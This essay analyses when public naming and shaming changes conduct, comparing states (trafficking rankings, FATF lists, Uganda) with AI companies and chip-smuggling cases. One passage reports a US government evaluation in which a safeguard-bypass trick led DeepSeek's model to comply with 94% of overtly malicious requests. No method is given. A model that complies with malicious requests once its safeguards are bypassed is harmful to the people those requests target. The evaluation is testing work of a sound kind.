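The State Department chose countries where it had reliable information about a significant trafficking problem, and these countries might have passed laws sooner anyway. Kelley and Simmons checked for this and found that the countries with the worst ratings were generally poor candidates for reform, with weaker civil liberties and more corruption. Publicity was not the only pressure, because since 2004 a country with a bad rating could also lose American aid, although the US rarely imposed that penalty.

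Passing a law is also easier than catching traffickers. openDemocracy's *Why don't we know if anti-trafficking initiatives work?* reports that Empower, a Thai organisation, claims a few hundred migrants are detained and deported as trafficking victims before each American report comes out. If that is true, Thailand improved its figures by harming some of the people the ranking was meant to protect.

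Countries knew which law the State Department wanted. Critics make a similarly clear demand of AI developers when they ask for a missing model card, but not when they ask for "adequate" safeguards.

### Criticism from rivals and allies

In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Rochelle Terman argues that the effect of criticism depends on who makes it. Governments condemn rivals often and harshly because they risk little by doing so. A rival has no friendly relationship to protect and can dismiss the accusation as an enemy's attack. Governments rarely condemn allies because they could lose trade or military cooperation, but an ally has more reason to listen when they do.

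In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, governments comment on each other's human-rights records, and the government under review says which recommendations it accepts. Across more than 40,000 recommendations, governments were gentler with their strategic partners, but were more likely to accept a partner's recommendation than a substantively identical one from another country. A government that accepts a recommendation may not carry it out, or may have already planned to.

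Criticism from abroad can also make defiance popular. After Western governments condemned a harsh bill against homosexuality in Uganda, and some suspended aid, Ugandans came to see the bill as a symbol of independence. Terman writes in Public Seminar that this left President Museveni, who had apparently wanted a more moderate outcome, little room to back down. He signed the bill in 2014. Democracies may react similarly. Keen (2025), reviewing the book, reports that Americans in Terman's survey experiments largely supported international criticism over human rights until it targeted the United States.

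The decision rule from the first section can include this reaction. Let H be what the accused gains at home by defying the accuser. The violation does not pay if

pF + q(R − H) > G

When H is larger than R, publicity makes the violation more attractive. Suppose a government would lose $100 million in aid and trade if it were publicly named (R), but its leaders value the extra support at home at $150 million (H). A 50% chance of being named then adds an expected $25 million to the benefit of the violation, and a 100% chance adds $50 million.

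A government may keep accusing a rival even if the rival's conduct gets worse, because it can have other reasons to speak. Aloisi (2024), in another review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, lists several, including impressing voters at home and damaging the rival's reputation.

Staying quiet can also do harm. Keen, who has studied famine in Sudan, found that reluctance to criticise the government in the late 1980s did serious damage, and that public exposure eventually helped to end the famine. He also warns that working quietly with an abusive government can turn into complicity.

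### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, publishes a "grey list" of countries whose controls on money laundering and terrorist financing are too weak, and a separate list of more serious cases. Its recommendations aren't legally binding. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) argues that the lists work because banks move money out of listed countries. Under that pressure, many more governments made terrorist financing a crime.

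Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question whether banks react to a listing. Morse's figures imply that listing a country reduces its banks' cross-border liabilities by about 14%, but that estimate uses only 656 quarterly observations because of gaps in the economic data. With 2,680 observations, the fall is about 2% and could easily be due to chance. There is no clear damage to foreign investment or World Bank aid either. Banks already consult many other lists and buy detailed information about individual clients, so a warning about a whole country may add little to what they know.

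Governments still fear being listed. One official compared the prospect to "a gun to the head". If Case-Ruchala and Nance are right, countries changed their laws to avoid a loss that mostly would not have happened.

AI developers might do the same, but probably not for as long. A finance minister can't easily tell whether foreign banks are leaving because of a list or a recession, but a developer can see its subscriptions and usage every day. After a few scandals with little effect on either, its managers may stop worrying about the next one.

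### Point by point

| Difference | A state | An AI company | Which is easier to change by naming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An authority above it that can punish | Usually none | Regulators and courts wherever it does business | The company, if they act |
| Stakeholders who can leave | Investors can, most citizens can't | Customers, staff and investors | The company, if a competitor behaves better |
| A single measurable goal | No: security, growth and staying in power compete | Mostly revenue or profit | The company if the fix is cheap, neither if the violation pays well |
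| Leaders who can be replaced | At elections, or only by force | By the board, within days | The company, unless founders control it |
| National identity that criticism can rally | Strong | Usually weak | The company |
| Ability to retaliate | Trade restrictions, expulsions, force | Lawsuits, lobbying, refusing access | The company, if the accuser is a government |
| How easily outsiders can verify the violation | Laws are public, and many groups report on conduct | Tests and customer records are private | The state |

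Six of the seven differences can favour naming companies, but legal authority over the target probably matters most. No foreign court could have forced Uganda's government to drop the law against homosexuality, which the country's own Constitutional Court annulled in August 2014 because parliament had passed it without a quorum. California, however, can sue OpenAI, and the US government can cut off a chip exporter's supplies. Publicity about a company can therefore lead to a penalty that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the company. This advantage disappears when the authority does nothing, as has been the case so far with the allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53.

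Whether customers can leave seems to matter less. Massachusetts water suppliers apparently reduced their violations even though households could not switch to another supplier. OpenAI's customers could switch, but the company kept growing after the Hugging Face attack.

A company that pursues only profit is easier to predict than a state. Its managers can compare the cost of a fix with the likely loss of sales, and they are unlikely to pay millions of dollars just to avoid looking weak. But by the same calculation, they have reason to continue a violation that earns more than it costs. A president who cares about his place in history might give in to criticism that such a company would ignore.

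Boards can dismiss a chief executive much faster than most countries can replace a president, but some boards can't in practice. Anthropic's founders will largely control the company even after it sells shares to the public. A new chief executive also faces the same competitors, so the company's conduct may not change.

No AI company could threaten a government with economic retaliation, as Saudi Arabia threatened the US over criticism of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi's murder. But most of the groups that accuse AI developers are small organisations with few lawyers, and for them a rich company in their own country may be a more dangerous target than a distant government. In 2025, as part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI served subpoenas on the Midas Project and Encode, which had both criticised it. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics, while the groups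 saw the subpoenas as an attempt to intimidate them.

Verification is the one difference that favours naming states, and it can outweigh several of the others. Hafner-Burton could use annual US government reports on almost every country, and Kelley and Simmons could look up the year in which a country passed a law. Nobody publishes a comparable annual record of what happens inside each AI developer. This makes q small in the decision rule, which reduces the effect of even a severe reputational loss.

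Naming should therefore work better on companies than on states when outsiders can see the violation and a regulator is willing to act. Outsiders can see that a safety document is missing, and a regulator is often willing to act now that some laws require one. When a laboratory skips an internal test, neither condition holds until somebody reveals it.

### A company its government needs

Nvidia is legally much easier to punish than a foreign state, but in 2025 and 2026 the US government sometimes treated it more like an important ally. Insiders alleged that Commerce Department officials had held back smuggling investigations after meeting Nvidia's executives. The department's leadership denied this. President Trump helped bring back its chief executive after the shares fell. Nvidia is so large that punishing it also hurts pension funds, the stock market and the government's own plans for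 AI.

Terman's account of allies fits Nvidia's case surprisingly well. Criticism from inside the government was slow to become public, but Nvidia took private requests seriously. It banned Megaspeed a month after the Commerce Department asked for its sales records, whereas a year of newspaper stories produced mostly denials. But the request may have worked because Commerce can withhold export licences, so the case doesn't show that friendship made the criticism persuasive.

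An allied state can refuse an inspection or leave an agreement, but Nvidia has to answer a subpoena and can't export without a licence where the law requires one. Nvidia's protection also depends on a few officials, who may change their minds or lose their jobs. Other parts of the government can act without them, as the Treasury Secretary did when he criticised the Commerce Department on television. So can Congress, state prosecutors and foreign governments.

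A smaller supplier gets less protection, because if the US cut off a minor server company, its customers could buy elsewhere and few voters would notice. Naming may therefore work worst on the companies that ship the most chips, where a change in conduct would matter most.

### Chinese developers and American accusers

The Chinese developer DeepSeek had made no promises to the US government when the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation comparing three of the company's models with American ones at the end of September 2025. CAISI found that when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

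The gap is large, and other researchers can test for it because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as evidence that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. DeepSeek's supporters could easily see the evaluation as advertising for its competitors. According to Keen, Terman gives such ulterior motives as one reason criticism of rivals lacks credibility.

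DeepSeek does not appear to have publicly answered CAISI. It released another model, V3.2, that December, and it still had no published safety framework in June 2026. A company could improve its safeguards without publishing a framework, so the best test would be to try the same trick on DeepSeek's later models.

DeepSeek also loses little if foreign users leave. Many of them never paid, because people can run its models for free on their own computers. Some Chinese customers may prefer a company that the US government criticises, though nobody seems to have measured this. In the extended decision rule, R is small and H could be positive.

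In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used its Claude models without permission to train their own. In this technique, called distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. Anthropic said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude.

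| Company | Exchanges with Claude alleged by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

These claims remain allegations. Anthropic has the account records, and outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to each company. It also competes with all three, and it used the accusation to argue for export controls on chips. Critics called Anthropic hypocritical because it had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

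The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters, and none is widely known to have admitted the copying or promised to stop. If the copying did stop, the reason could be that Anthropic closed accounts and improved its detection. Anthropic could not tell from its records whether a developer had stopped copying or had found a better way to hide it.

MiniMax was the most exposed to investors' reactions, because its shares had begun trading in Hong Kong a month before the accusation. An event study could test whether the share price fell in response, but the result might be hard to interpret, since some investors could see successful copying as a cheap way to catch up.

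### When Chinese developers do respond

DeepSeek has responded to outsiders who controlled something it wanted, such as access to a market. In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator raised concerns about how DeepSeek handled personal data, and the company suspended new downloads of its app there. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without proper consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, told the regulator it had stopped sending users' questions to a Chinese company, and returned to the app stores in late April.

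South Korea could keep DeepSeek out of its own market, so it did not need to persuade the Chinese public. The changes to DeepSeek's privacy policy are public, but users have to rely on the company and the regulator to know where their data goes.

Scientists have some influence too. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. When Nature published DeepSeek's paper on the R1 model that September, the company's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, although its training data from the web could have included text written by other models. They also added information about the training data and the model's safety at the request of the journal's reviewers.

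Reviewers can recommend against publication, and researchers everywhere value a paper in Nature. DeepSeek chose to submit the paper, so its response may reveal more about what it wanted than about the accusation. But the exchange produced more detail than the American government's evaluation appears to have.

Chinese AI companies might find Chinese critics harder to dismiss than American ones. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry association. If a Chinese university or regulator showed that a signatory had broken them, the company couldn't blame a foreign competitor. Such an accusation would test whether the companies ignore safety criticism in general or mainly criticism from the US.

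### Moving the country the chips pass through

Naming a company can embarrass the country where it operates. Singapore and Malaysia both want to attract data centres and keep good relations with the US, so a published smuggling case gives them a reason to act against companies that Washington can't easily reach.

At the end of January 2025, news outlets reported that US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had bought restricted Nvidia chips through Singapore. About four weeks later, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. Companies in Singapore had sent the servers on to Malaysia, and a minister said the servers might contain Nvidia chips. The government said its investigation had begun with an anonymous tip, so the charges may not have been a response to the publicity, although the timing suggests it.

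In the Megaspeed case, Singapore's police joined US agents for an inspection four months before newspapers reported the investigation, so private cooperation must have come before the publicity. The coverage mainly led the police to confirm that they were investigating.

In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring companies to get a permit and give 30 days' notice before exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country. News outlets had reported earlier that month that the US was drafting restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia therefore faced the threat of restrictions as well as embarrassment, much as China did when the US threatened to put more Chinese companies on the Entity List.

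Even with Malaysia's new permit in place, the US began requiring its own licences in November 2026 for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. This may be because Malaysia's rule failed to stop diversion, or because US officials wanted more control whatever Malaysia did.

Taiwan did more than issue a new rule. In August 2026, its prosecutors charged nine people over servers bound for China, five months after the US charged three people connected with Super Micro. The American case may have helped the Taiwanese one by revealing names and methods, but Taiwan's prosecutors could have started work before the American case became public.

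No government yet ranks transit countries on how well they prevent chip diversion. The trafficking report suggests that a ranking might lead more of them to pass export laws, particularly if the lowest grade put their chip supply at risk. It also shows the danger of grading countries on how many people they arrest. A government could raise that number by arresting a few couriers each year while larger shipments continued, so a useful ranking would have to be based on checks that the servers were still in the data centres that ordered them.
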